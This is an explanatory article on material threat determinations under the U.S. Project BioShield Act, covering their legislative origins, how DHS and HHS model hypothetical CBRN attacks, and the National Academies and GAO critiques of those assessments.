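# Material threat determinations under Project BioShield: official hazard findings made before an attack

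## What is a material threat determination, and why was it created?

A material threat determination is a formal finding by the United States Secretary of Homeland Security that a particular chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the American population badly enough to affect national security. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Secretary can make this finding even if no one has ever attacked the country with that agent. In practice, the finding matters mainly because officials need it before they can use BioShield's dedicated fund, the Special Reserve Fund, to buy a drug or vaccine against the agent.

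CBRN is officials' shorthand for "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear". The term covers nerve gas, the bacterium that causes anthrax, radioactive material from a "dirty bomb", and the radiation from a nuclear explosion. In this field, a countermeasure is a drug, vaccine or medical device that prevents, diagnoses or treats harm from a CBRN agent. The federal government keeps countermeasures in the Strategic National Stockpile, its store of medicines and supplies for health emergencies. Legally, the stockpile also includes contracts that oblige vendors to supply these products, so not all of it is physically in storage.

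The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, decides whether an agent poses a material threat. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then assesses how exposure would affect public health and decides whether countermeasures are necessary. The Congressional Research Service's June 2007 report *Project BioShield* explains that a determination does not rank the agent against others, set its priority, or commit the government to pursuing a countermeasure.

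### Drugs without a market

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail. Five people died, thousands took antibiotics as a precaution, and the clean-up cost millions of dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's August 2004 legislative history, *Project BioShield*. Some staff who opened mail in congressional offices were exposed to the spores.

The death toll would have been higher if antibiotics had not worked against that strain. Doctors had nothing comparable for many other agents. They had no licensed vaccine for botulinum toxin, plague, tularemia or many of the viral haemorrhagic fevers (which include Ebola), and no specific treatment for smallpox.

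In early 2002, the White House (2002) expected the government's existing stockpile to hold enough antibiotics by the end of that fiscal year to treat 20 million people for diseases such as anthrax, plague and tularemia. Companies make antibiotics anyway because ordinary patients need them. Botulism antitoxin was harder to supply. According to a cost estimate in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Project BioShield Act of 2003* (2003), a report on the bill, HHS held some antitoxin, but nobody manufactured it any longer, and making more would require horse serum and a slow, complicated process. The committee concluded that companies had "little incentive" to develop a product that the federal government might buy only once.

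Kadlec (2013), in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, a policy brief for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that developing a new commercial drug or vaccine could take more than ten years and cost more than $1 billion. Even among the 50 largest pharmaceutical companies, only about one candidate in six gets through the three phases of clinical trials. Few firms would accept those odds for a product whose only possible customer might never order it. The missing market was probably only part of the explanation, since the Congressional Research Service also listed fear of lawsuits over side effects and the failure of an earlier Defense Department effort to develop such products.

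Project BioShield let the government contract to buy a countermeasure still in development, at a set quantity and price, and pay mostly on delivery. This removed much of the risk that a successful product would have no buyer. If a product failed in the laboratory or in trials, the company would still bear most of the loss.

### Why Congress put a threat finding in front of the money

President George W. Bush announced Project BioShield in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. He proposed almost $6 billion for vaccines and treatments against agents "like anthrax, botulinum toxin, Ebola, and plague" (quoted in CIDRAP News, *Bush initiative would promote new defenses against bioterror diseases*, 2003). Six days later, the White House fact sheet *President Details Project BioShield* (2003) spread the estimated $6 billion over ten years.

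The administration wanted a permanent, indefinite appropriation, which would have let the President spend whatever the purchases required, at his discretion and outside the annual budget process. It predicted spending of about $5.6 billion over the decade, while the Congressional Budget Office expected about $8.1 billion. Congress preferred a fixed sum and in October 2003 appropriated $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013, before it had finished writing the rules for spending it. The House had passed its BioShield bill in July 2003 by 421 votes to 2. The Senate passed an amended bill in May 2004 by 99 to 0, the House agreed to it that July, and Bush signed it on 21 July.

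Because the sum was fixed, someone had to choose which threats to spend it on. At a hearing on 6 June 2003, Christopher Cox, chairman of the House Select Committee on Homeland Security, said that potential threats were virtually infinite but money was finite (House Select Committee on Homeland Security, 2004). A day earlier, John Shadegg, who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, had called the determination a "critical trigger" for the special funding. His Democratic counterpart, Bennie Thompson, was warier. In a statement published in *Does the Homeland Security Act of 2002 Give the Department the Tools* (House Select Committee on Homeland Security, 2004), Thompson asked which vaccines the money would buy and what information lay behind the department's view of the need. He also pointed out that the country had just gone to war over Iraqi weapons that nobody had found. The finding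 therefore appealed both to members who wanted to set priorities and to members who distrusted official claims about weapons.

Kadlec describes the mechanism as a way to limit purchases to products that the CBRN threat called for and that had no commercial market. The threat condition is consistent with the hearings, but Kadlec overstates the market condition. Two of the Senate bills would have excluded any countermeasure with a significant commercial market, whereas the enacted law only requires the HHS Secretary to consider whether such a market is lacking. A broad antibiotic that is also sold to hospitals can qualify.

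Homeland Security was a less obvious choice to make the finding. HHS already kept a list of agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health. But Cox wanted a judgment that combined how dangerous an agent is in itself with intelligence about what terrorists could do with it. The new department was badly placed to supply that in 2003. Agres reported in *Microbiologists wanting*, a news article for *The Scientist*, that the department had one microbiology intelligence analyst. The Act authorised money to hire more.

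The administration planned purchases without waiting for material threat determinations. By June 2003, officials had told the Congressional Budget Office that they planned to buy seven countermeasures against five agents: smallpox, anthrax, botulinum toxin, plague and Ebola. Homeland Security did not issue the determinations that would permit the plague and Ebola purchases until September 2006, about three years later.

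### The wording of the standard

Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the Homeland Security Secretary, consulting the HHS Secretary and other agencies as appropriate, must assess "current and emerging threats" from CBRN agents on an ongoing basis and determine which of those agents "present a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security".

The statute does not define "material threat". Lawyers generally use "material" for something significant enough to matter to a decision, but that does little to clarify the phrase here. An early Senate bill would have had the Secretary identify agents that pose a material risk *of use* against the population, which suggests a concern with how likely someone is to use them. The enacted text uses the House's phrase, "material threat", and does not mention likelihood. The change is weak evidence of what Congress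 intended, because the final bill took over most of the House's procurement language and the Congressional Research Service recorded the difference without giving a reason for it.

It is also unclear whether a threat must come from an enemy. In its report on the bill, *Project BioShield Act of 2003* (2003), the House Select Committee on Homeland Security expected terrorist use to be a significant factor, but it also encouraged both Secretaries to consider antibiotic-resistant organisms and fast-spreading viruses, whether they spread naturally or through terrorism. The report is evidence of what some legislators intended, but it does not bind the Secretary.

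The phrase "against the United States population" focuses on people, specifically the general public. An agent that threatens only crops or only troops overseas does not obviously qualify. Congress gave the Defense Secretary similar purchasing powers for the armed forces in a separate law.

The last phrase, "sufficient to affect national security", was not in the House bill. It seems to require more than ordinary harm to public health, but the statute does not define how much more. The 2001 letters killed five people, a small number in a country of nearly 300 million, but they also led to the quarantine of congressional offices, and members were still complaining of delayed mail in June 2003. People could disagree about whether such an event meets the standard, depending on whether they are judging by deaths or by disruption to government.

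The standard for a determination includes no minimum number of deaths or exposures, no minimum probability of attack, no period within which an attack should be plausible, and no standard of proof. Congress was more specific about procedure, requiring the Secretary to use all relevant information the office is entitled to, at any level of classification. The two Secretaries must promptly notify the responsible committees of each determination and, under later amendments, send Congress all current determinations by 15 March each year. Congress amended the surrounding section several times between 2006 and 2022 but did not change the standard.

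This vagueness lets a Secretary act on an emerging agent when the evidence is thin, without first proving that it would kill some prescribed number of people. It also leaves outsiders with no fixed threshold against which to check the determination. In practice, the department relies on the material threat assessment, a classified study of a modelled attack, to make the wording somewhat more specific.

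### Hazard, threat, risk and emergency

People use the words "hazard", "threat", "risk" and "emergency" loosely, and the name "material threat determination" adds to the confusion. A can of petrol in a garden shed is a hazard because petrol burns, even if nobody goes near the shed. There is a threat if a neighbour has matches, knows where the key is and has talked about burning the place down. The risk is how likely a fire is this year and how much damage it would do. There is an emergency if smoke is coming under the door, or if the neighbour is crossing the lawn with the matches.

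Despite its name, a material threat determination is a kind of hazard finding, an official conclusion that something could cause grave harm, with no claim about whether the harm has happened or how likely it is. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security (2005) described the task as working out which agents would significantly affect national security "if released". That judgment can be correct even if the chance of release is low or unknown.

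The fit is imperfect because the determination does involve evidence about enemies. The statute requires the Secretary to assess threats using intelligence, and members of Congress had particular enemies in mind. Shadegg cited the September 11 terrorists' interest in crop dusters and a video of al Qaeda testing nerve agents on dogs. But the Secretary does not have to name an attacker or estimate the likelihood of an attack. Homeland Security considers likelihood separately, in the terrorism risk assessment, where it ranks many agents against one another.

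Congress included a separate emergency procedure in the same Act so that doctors could use unapproved medicines in a crisis. In the version that the House Select Committee on Homeland Security reported, the HHS Secretary could declare an emergency if the Homeland Security Secretary found an actual or potential national emergency involving "a heightened risk of attack" with a specified agent. This did not require an attack to have taken place, but it did require the risk to have increased, and the declaration lapsed after a year unless the HHS Secretary renewed it. A material threat determination does not require an increase in risk, and the statute gives it no expiry date.

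### What "before any attack" means

The Secretary may make a determination about an agent that nobody has ever used as a weapon, because the law does not require an incident first. Anthrax attacks had already killed five people when the Secretary made a determination about anthrax, so that finding came early only in relation to a possible later attack, perhaps a much larger one. By contrast, Homeland Security had issued determinations for both the Ebola and Marburg viruses by the end of 2006, with no known attack on Americans using either.

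An attack is not enough to produce a determination, either. In October 2003 the toxin ricin was found at a postal facility in South Carolina, and the Secret Service intercepted a ricin letter addressed to the White House. The following February, ricin was found in a Senate office. Ricin poisoning had no approved treatment, yet the Congressional Research Service did not include ricin in its June 2007 list of agents with determinations. One plausible reason is that officials doubted ricin could harm enough people at once to affect national security. Anthrax was also sent in envelopes, but an attacker could in principle release it over a city.

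## How does Homeland Security assess an attack that has not happened?

Homeland Security models a hypothetical attack in a study called a material threat assessment. Each assessment covers a single agent or class of agents and estimates how many people a plausible, high-consequence attack would expose. The department classifies these studies, so outsiders know about the method mostly from testimony and audits.

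John Vitko, who directed the department's work on chemical and biological countermeasures, described the procedure to a Senate subcommittee in *Crossing the Valley of Death* (Vitko, 2005). In his account, intelligence analysts first report what terrorists can and want to do. Scientists then judge whether a terrorist could obtain, produce and spread the agent. The department uses both judgments to build an attack scenario, and estimates how many people the attack would expose and over how large an area. The Secretary then decides whether those consequences are serious enough to justify a determination.

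### When the intelligence is silent

The first step concerns the capabilities, plans and intentions of terrorists and other "non-state actors". Vitko did not mention hostile governments, although the statute does not exclude them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Biodefense* (2017) that the State Department had judged five countries, including Russia and North Korea, to be breaking the treaty against biological weapons. The omission may not matter much for buying medicine, since a patient needs the same drug whoever released the agent, but it could affect the size of the attack that officials imagine.

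There is often little intelligence to report. Vitko told the senators that "lack of intelligence on a threat does not mean lack of a threat", and gave this as the reason for the second step, the study of technical feasibility.

The reasoning is sound, within limits. A lack of intelligence reports about a plot is evidence of safety only to the extent that the agencies would have heard about one. A government weapons programme needs buildings, staff and a budget, which someone may notice, but a few people working in a rented room might leave almost no trace. If the agencies would detect only one such plot in three, hearing nothing lowers the odds of a plot by just a third.

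But a rule like this makes it hard for intelligence to rule out an agent as a threat. Bennie Thompson's 2003 complaint about the missing Iraqi weapons applies here too. Officials who can treat a lack of evidence as consistent with a threat may convince themselves that one exists. The feasibility study is the main check on this, because Homeland Security must conclude that a plotter could succeed, even though it does not have to find one.

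The Congressional Research Service reported in 2007 that the department consulted between 30 and 40 outside subject-matter experts during an assessment. The mix of experts probably matters more than the number, because laboratory scientists who have handled an agent for years may underestimate how much trouble a beginner would have with it.

### Building the scenario

According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), an audit of how the two departments assess these agents, Homeland Security next asks intelligence officials to define plausible, high-consequence attacks that terrorists seeking to cause as many casualties as possible might pursue. These criteria exclude attacks that nobody could mount, as well as small or clumsy ones.

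The imagined attacker is therefore both ambitious and competent. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and an attack in this kind of scenario would presumably be far larger. Assuming a large attack makes sense when deciding whether the country needs a special stock of medicine, because ordinary hospitals can cope with many small attacks. The resulting number describes a bad case that experts consider achievable. It should not be read as a forecast, because the most likely attack could be much smaller.

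Other agencies have a say in the scenario, to a varying degree. GAO counted 17 assessments between 2004 and 2010 and found at least four different ways of consulting other agencies. For most of the assessments, Homeland Security first talked to HHS about whether it needed a new study and what attack the study should cover. Sometimes it then held one workshop on the proposed approach and another on the draft, and sometimes only the second. One assessment had neither the early discussion nor any workshop. (Homeland Security had no written procedure for any of this, a gap that the next section takes up.)

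HHS had reason to want a part in these choices, because it uses the finished study to decide which medicines to buy and how many. If the scenario leaves out something that affects treatment, HHS has to work around the omission. In 2010, years after the Secretary had issued the smallpox determination, HHS asked for a new assessment of smallpox. Its officials said that Homeland Security involved them more closely in that one, but they had no assurance that it would do so again.

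### Exposures, doses and the Secretary's decision

Once the scenario is fixed, the modellers estimate how many people would receive each level of dose. They separate the levels because someone close to a release may become very sick, while someone at its edge may take in too little to fall ill.

Vitko said that some of the key quantities in these estimates were uncertain by factors of ten to a hundred. In one scenario the main unknown might be the smallest amount of an agent that can infect a person, and in another, how long the agent survives in the environment. Even with a carefully modelled exposure pattern, an assessment can therefore leave open whether thousands or tens of thousands of people would fall ill.

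The Secretary then must decide whether the consequences are large enough to be "of significant concern to our national security", in Vitko's words. The statute sets no threshold, so if modelling supports an estimate that an attack would expose 50,000 people, the Secretary must still judge whether that is enough. An assessment does not automatically lead to a determination. By June 2011, according to GAO, Homeland Security had assessed 17 agents and issued determinations for 14 of them.

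### Who does the work in 2026

For most of the programme's history, Homeland Security's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, carried out the assessments. In 2011, GAO named the directorate's Chemical and Biological Division as the responsible unit. In 2017, GAO reported that the division, by then called the Chemical and Biological Defense Division, did the work in collaboration with HHS.

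The department has since reorganised this field twice. It first combined its nuclear detection office with most of its health office into a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. Defense Daily's *New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model* reported that the new office also took in small parts of the Science and Technology Directorate. Congress then allowed the department to break up the office through section 513 of the 2026 appropriations act, and an accompanying statement directed where the office's programmes and resources should go (Painter, 2026, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*). The act became law on 30 April 2026, judging by the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

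The CWMD office had closed by mid-May, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a specialist blog about chemical security. Its training staff had moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. An assistant secretary had led the office's work, but a civil-service coordinator was to oversee it now that it was dispersed, and Coyle expected it to lose influence as a result.

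If material threat assessments never left the Science and Technology Directorate, the break-up did not move them. The directorate still works on biological threats. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported in September that biosurveillance, which includes detecting biological agents, was one of the directorate's three main priorities and that it planned to hire more people for it. This is only indirect evidence that the directorate does the assessments, because detecting a release differs from modelling one in advance. The directorate is the most likely place for the assessments in 2026, but the public documents on the reorganisation do not confirm this.

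### From exposures to patients

HHS produces a consequence modelling report, which uses the exposure figures from the material threat assessment to estimate how many people would become ill, go to hospital or die. Since 2006, HHS has produced these reports through the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency body that sets priorities for countermeasures and includes Homeland Security and the Defense Department.

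An example with invented numbers shows the basic arithmetic. Suppose an attack with a fictional agent would expose 625,000 people, 400,000 to a low dose and 225,000 to a high one. Suppose also that, without treatment, 30% of the low-dose group and 80% of the high-dose group would fall ill. That makes 120,000 patients from the first group and 180,000 from the second, or 300,000 in total.

Real reports include many more variables. GAO's list includes the quantity of agent released, the timing of the release, environmental conditions, the make-up of the population and the speed of treatment. Some reports allow for differences in height, weight and lung function between people of different ages and sexes, because these can change the course of a disease. Others compare people who inhale an agent with people who get it on their skin.

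HHS also models the response. Officials might learn of an attack from environmental sampling, or only when patients start arriving at hospitals. They then need time to begin handing out medicine and to get it to everyone who should have it. By varying these delays, the modellers can estimate how soon people must receive a countermeasure to prevent large numbers of deaths. The result can change which drugs are worth buying, because a drug that works only in the first hours after exposure is of little use if it takes more than a week to deliver.

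The number of treatments needed can be much larger than the number of expected patients. HHS buys countermeasures both to treat people who are already ill and to prevent illness in people who may have been exposed. In the invented attack, doctors could not tell which 300,000 of the 625,000 exposed people would become sick. They might have to offer a preventive drug to all 625,000, and to many others who could not rule out exposure.

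In its written comments on the 2011 audit, HHS complained that the auditors had treated modelling reports as a finished product. The reports are used to write what HHS calls scenario-based requirements, which set out the agent, the course of the disease and the number of injuries of each type. These documents then support requirements for particular products. By then HHS had issued 19 modelling reports, four of them on anthrax. Some of the anthrax reports examined the cost of countermeasures and different ways of using the vaccine, as well as medical need.

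Five of the 19 HHS assessments covered groups of chemical agents, including two groups of nerve agents, although none of the 14 determinations that GAO listed was for a chemical agent. By law, HHS does these assessments after a determination, but it evidently did some of them earlier, as soon as it had exposure estimates to work from.

### Adding the likelihood of an attack

Homeland Security estimates how likely the attack is in its terrorism risk assessment, not in the steps described so far. Under presidential directives, it uses that assessment to rank many agents by combining the likelihood of an attack with its consequences.

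According to GAO, analysts base the likelihood of an attack mainly on what an adversary would probably choose to do and how vulnerable American population centres are to such an attack. They draw partly on intelligence to judge the adversary's choice. Computers then simulate millions of hypothetical attacks with different likelihoods and consequences. A small but fairly likely attack therefore counts towards an agent's ranking, whereas a material threat assessment would leave it out.

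Homeland Security completed the first of these studies, on biological agents, in 2006. Vitko had told the Senate the year before that it would cover 23 agents from the lists kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), plus some drug-resistant and emerging ones. The National Academies, which reviewed the method, put the final number at 28. The method was a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had used to study accidents at nuclear power stations. They break an accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each one, and combine the estimates.

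Terrorism analysts have nothing like the failure records that engineers often have for pumps and valves, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* points out, so they base their probabilities on intelligence and expert opinion. Scientific data can at least improve estimates of an attack's consequences. GAO reported in 2017 that Homeland Security's biodefence laboratory chose much of its research by looking for gaps in the biological risk assessment. It gave priority to data that were very uncertain and had a large effect on the estimated consequences. Since 2010 the laboratory's results had led the department to update its data on eight agents.

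Homeland Security later produced separate assessments for chemical agents and planned one for radiological and nuclear threats. It combines the results into a single ranking across biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A 2007 presidential directive required officials to use that ranking to set priorities for developing and buying countermeasures. The likelihood of an attack is therefore supposed to affect what the government buys, even though it is not considered in the material threat determination.

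The Congressional Research Service wrote that the 2006 ranking also helped determine which agents received a material threat assessment. It cannot have been the only basis for that choice. In June 2005, before the ranking existed, Vitko said that assessments of plague, tularemia and the viral haemorrhagic fevers were already under way, and identified these as agents in Category A, the CDC's highest-priority group. The ranking may have mattered more for later additions such as typhus and glanders.

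### Two agents, two orderings

The two kinds of study can rank the same agents differently. The invented agent A would harm 300,000 people. If the probability of an attack with it in any one year is 0.0005, or one in 2,000, the expected harm is 300,000 × 0.0005 = 150 casualties a year. A second invented agent, B, would harm only 20,000 people, but if the yearly probability of an attack with it is 0.02, or one in 50, the expected harm is 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 casualties a year.

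Attack A would do more harm if it happened, but B has the higher expected harm. An official who knew only the size of each attack would worry more about A, while one who also knew the probabilities might fund preparations for B first. If the probabilities stay the same from year to year, the chance of at least one attack within a decade is about 18% for B and about 0.5% for A.

The scenario figure is still useful. An "expected" 150 casualties a year is an average over many years with no attack and a very few in which 300,000 people are harmed. A stockpile with 150 courses of treatment would be almost useless in one of those few years. If the government decides to prepare for A, it has to plan for something close to the full scenario. Likelihood is more helpful for deciding which agent to prepare for first.

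The order is also sensitive to the assumed probabilities. A would overtake B if its yearly probability were above about one in 750, less than three times the figure assumed here. Vitko's uncertainties of ten to a hundred times would be more than enough to reverse the ranking. Those uncertainties concerned laboratory and environmental quantities, which scientists can test by experiment, unlike the frequency of future terrorist attacks.

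The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but concluded that simply multiplying the three was not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. Multiplication works when the quantities are independent, but a terrorist can react to the defences, so the probabilities depend partly on what the government buys. If the government announced a large stock of treatments for B, an attacker might switch to A, and the one-in-2,000 figure would then be too low.

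### Is it a threat assessment or a risk assessment?

In its 2011 audit, GAO used "risk assessment" for three kinds of study: Homeland Security's material threat assessments, its terrorism risk assessments and the HHS modelling reports. HHS objected that a material threat assessment measures threat, which is only one component of risk, and does not estimate the probability that someone will use the agent. HHS had raised the point before, and the auditors had replied that they preferred to use "risk" more generically. This time HHS asked to put its objection on the official record.

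GAO agreed that neither a material threat assessment nor a modelling report contains all three elements of risk together with a probability, and it changed some of its wording. But it kept the label, arguing that material threat assessments cover threat and vulnerability, that modelling reports cover consequence and vulnerability, and that these studies, along with the terrorism risk assessments, measure risk as the departments define it.

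Homeland Security's official glossary defines risk as the possibility that something bad will happen, which analysts are to judge from the threats, vulnerabilities and consequences involved. GAO described the department's definition of "risk assessment" in two slightly different ways, once as assigning probabilities to outcomes and once as assigning "values" to risks to inform decisions. The department's use of the term is defensible under the second wording but hard to defend under the first.

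HHS had the stronger argument on the point that matters for interpreting a determination. A member of Congress who hears that a finding is based on a "risk assessment" could reasonably suppose that someone has judged an attack to be likely. Only the terrorism risk assessment includes a judgment of how likely an attack is. An official could learn from a material threat assessment and a modelling report that an attack with agent A would harm 300,000 people, but could not calculate the 150 expected casualties a year without also knowing the likelihood of an attack.

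## How reliable are these assessments, and who can check them?

The most detailed public criticism of Homeland Security's methods concerns its terrorism risk assessment, which estimates how likely attacks are. Material threat assessments contain no such estimate, so only part of the criticism applies to them.

The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its 2006 risk assessment for biological agents. A committee began the review in August 2006 and published its conclusions in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

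### Treating terrorists as chance events

The 2006 assessment used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into successive steps. At each branch, experts estimated the probability that terrorists would, for example, choose a certain target or acquire a certain pathogen. The software multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with the estimated casualties. Five members of the committee explained their objection in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They said the experts assessed terrorists' decisions the way they would assess an earthquake or a reactor failure.

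Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can seek out weak targets and react to defences, so the committee wanted the probability of each choice an attacker might make to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would start from what the attackers want and can do, and work out what they would probably choose.

If attackers switch agents in response to a purchase, the purchase can increase expected casualties, as the two invented agents from the earlier example show. A (300,000 casualties, with a yearly probability of 0.0005) and B (20,000, with a probability of 0.02) together account for 150 + 400 = 550 expected casualties a year. If the government buys a treatment that cuts casualties from B to 1,000 and the probabilities stay fixed, the expected total falls to 150 + 20 = 170. But if a tenth of the attackers who would have used B switch to A, the yearly probability of A rises to 0.0025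 and that of B falls to 0.018. The expected total is then 750 + 18 = 768, which is higher than before the purchase, and a model with fixed probabilities would not show the increase.

Attackers may not be able to switch so easily. A may have started with a low probability because it is hard to make.

The committee suggested three kinds of model that could allow for such reactions. One treats both sides' choices as decisions and leaves only events such as a failed production run to chance. Another has three stages, in which the government invests in defences, the terrorists respond to what they can see, and the government then deals with the attack using what it bought. The last applies game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices.

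Parnell and colleagues also used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. Experts would have given small probabilities to al Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft. Multiplying those probabilities by the deaths would have produced a tiny number, and officials would have dismissed the risk. This argument is less convincing than the rest of their case, because any single plot described in enough detail has a small probability beforehand, and a risk model is supposed to add up thousands of such plots. The stronger point is that the terrorists chose the towers partly because so many people would die. Experts who estimate probability and consequence separately can miss that connection.

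### More detail than the data could support

The department asked its experts for a range of possible probabilities at each step, with a weight on each probability. Suppose an expert thinks the chance that a group could grow an agent is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Only the average, 20%, affects the expected casualties. The committee showed that using the averages alone would have left the analysis unchanged and required far less data.

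It made a related complaint about the disease models, which divide a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people and calculate how many move from one group to the next. The models needed figures that nobody had, because doctors have seen very few cases of some of these diseases. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the models' detail created an illusion of precision.

The department also presented its results as shares of the total risk. In the example above, A's share is 27% and B's is 73%. These shares would be the same if every attack were a hundred times less likely, so an official could use them to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether either deserved money that might otherwise go to flood defences.

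The committee also found outright mistakes, including one in the calculation of how many attacks to expect. It thought the department should drop repeated attacks from the model, because a first attack would change nearly every assumption behind the estimate of a second.

### The department's reply

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) received a draft of the review in January 2008 to check it for classified information, and also wrote a rebuttal. DHS (2008) pointed out that the review committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report a year earlier. The committee explained that it had since read the full assessment. DHS replied that the committee's chairman and another member had received copies in October 2006, months before the interim report came out.

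The department answered the main objection by saying that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they supplied their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted at a meeting in February 2007 that analysts could do this. Analysts can allow for a clever opponent, but their probabilities apply to the opponent's choice under present defences, so they have to make new estimates whenever the defences change.

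The department also criticized the committee's alternative models, which it read as assuming that terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm. A biological attack involves many complicated steps, and the government's own modellers could not always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, and DHS said no data on this existed.

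To show that specialists disagreed, the department commissioned two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll experts and review the literature. They sent their findings to the president of the National Academies in a May 2008 letter. The department concluded that using probabilities that experts assigned to terrorists' decisions was at worst scientifically debatable. The poll is weak evidence about who is right, because the criticised party commissioned it, but it is reasonable evidence that the question was open.

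The department's best argument was that the 2006 assessment had applied the disease model that the committee criticised to only six contagious agents out of 28, and that the committee had mistakenly reviewed a presentation about plans for 2008. Parnell and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the data could not support the model even for anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. If the department described its work correctly, much of the committee's criticism of the modelling applied to the next assessment, not the one under review.

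The department also said that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities, and that its White House customers wanted relative risks anyway. It admitted one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results.

The Department of Homeland Security later made many of the changes anyway. GAO reported in 2017 that a new biological assessment, issued that May, included models of adversaries' decisions. The assessment covered 37 agents and more than 600,000 scenarios with predicted effects, and the software calculated the consequences of each scenario 10,000 times. Officials said they had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations. They kept the probability ranges to record how confident the experts were. GAO did not check whether the changes had solved the problems.

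Many of the judgments came from a survey that only 15 experts answered. Repeating a calculation 10,000 times shows how much the answer varies under the experts' assumptions, but it cannot correct an assumption that all 15 got wrong. More usefully, the new assessment recorded whether each judgment came from official reporting or from the contributor's own opinion.

### What carries over to a material threat assessment

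A material threat assessment does not estimate the probability of an attack, so the objections to fixed probabilities, expert ranges and relative scores do not apply to it. Most of the argument about disease models does not apply either, because the assessment estimates how many people would be exposed but not how many would fall ill. That argument does apply to the HHS modelling reports, which estimate the number of patients from the number of people exposed.

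The scenarios in a material threat assessment involve terrorists who want to cause as many casualties as possible. In its rebuttal, Homeland Security called it unrealistic to assume that terrorists would know how to maximize casualties. By the department's own reasoning, a real group might fall well short of the modelled attack. Intelligence officials must judge the scenario plausible, which limits the exaggeration, but outsiders cannot see how strictly they apply that test.

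Poor data also affect both kinds of study. Scientists have done little research on some of the agents, so analysts have often relied on data from substitutes or unrelated organisms. According to GAO, Homeland Security revised 62 data points after the 2010 biological risk assessment because of work at its biodefence laboratory. By then it had already completed 17 material threat assessments. Unless the department updated those assessments, some of their exposure estimates may rest on figures it has since replaced.

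A wrong estimate matters less for the determination than for the purchase that follows. If an assessment estimated 500,000 exposures when the correct figure was 100,000, the Secretary might well reach the same conclusion, but HHS could buy several times too much medicine.

### Seventeen assessments without written rules

In 2011, GAO audited how Homeland Security had produced its 17 assessments, but did not test whether any exposure estimate was right. It found that the department's consultations with other agencies varied, and criticised the lack of written procedures for them.

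Officials told GAO that coordination had depended on personal relationships. One official said the department had sometimes skipped the workshops with other agencies to save on travel and other costs, and had contacted individual experts instead. This may have worked while the same people stayed in their jobs, but it left their successors little guidance, and anyone comparing two assessments could not assume that both had received the same scrutiny.

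Homeland Security had tried to settle part of the problem in July 2008, when it sent HHS a draft agreement on how the departments would issue material threat determinations. HHS refused to sign because its officials disagreed with some of the principles and were concerned about how much say they would have over the assumptions and data in the assessments. HHS officials told the auditors in May 2011 that the departments had still not resolved these concerns.

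The two departments finally agreed in late 2012 on a joint plan for conducting assessments and issuing determinations. Homeland Security's under secretary for science signed it on 10 October and the HHS assistant secretary for preparedness on 15 November, according to GAO's follow-up. The plan set out each department's responsibilities and the procedures they would follow, and GAO accepted it as fulfilling the spirit of its recommendation. HHS later cited the plan as evidence that written procedures existed for its own modelling reports.

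All 14 determinations that GAO listed in 2011 came before the plan, so Homeland Security made them under the loose arrangements that the auditors had criticised. The determinations could still be right.

### Whether anyone used the results

Even an accurate assessment can have little effect. In *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), GAO examined 12 of Homeland Security's plans for responding to CBRN incidents. The department had directly used its risk assessments for only two. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven, but they had no documents showing how, so GAO could not confirm it. They had not used the assessments for the other three, and for two of those they had not known the assessments existed.

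By then, the department had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments. These probably include the material threat assessments, since GAO had listed 17 of those and seven terrorism risk assessments the year before.

These results provide little evidence about medicine, because HHS uses material threat assessments to decide what to buy, while response plans also cover other things. GAO found the plans and assessments generally consistent. Still, if planners within Homeland Security had not heard of the department's assessments, they were not testing the assumptions either, and regular users are often the first to notice that a figure makes no sense.

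GAO recommended written guidance on when officials should use the assessments. Homeland Security agreed, but in April 2016 it said it had put the work on hold indefinitely while it developed new analytical tools. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### Has the government exaggerated bioterrorism?

The National Academies committee called a biological attack by terrorists "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era" and thought that a deliberately started pandemic could cause millions of casualties. Parnell and colleagues wanted a better model because they took the threat seriously, and they wrote that even small groups or individuals could overcome the technical barriers.

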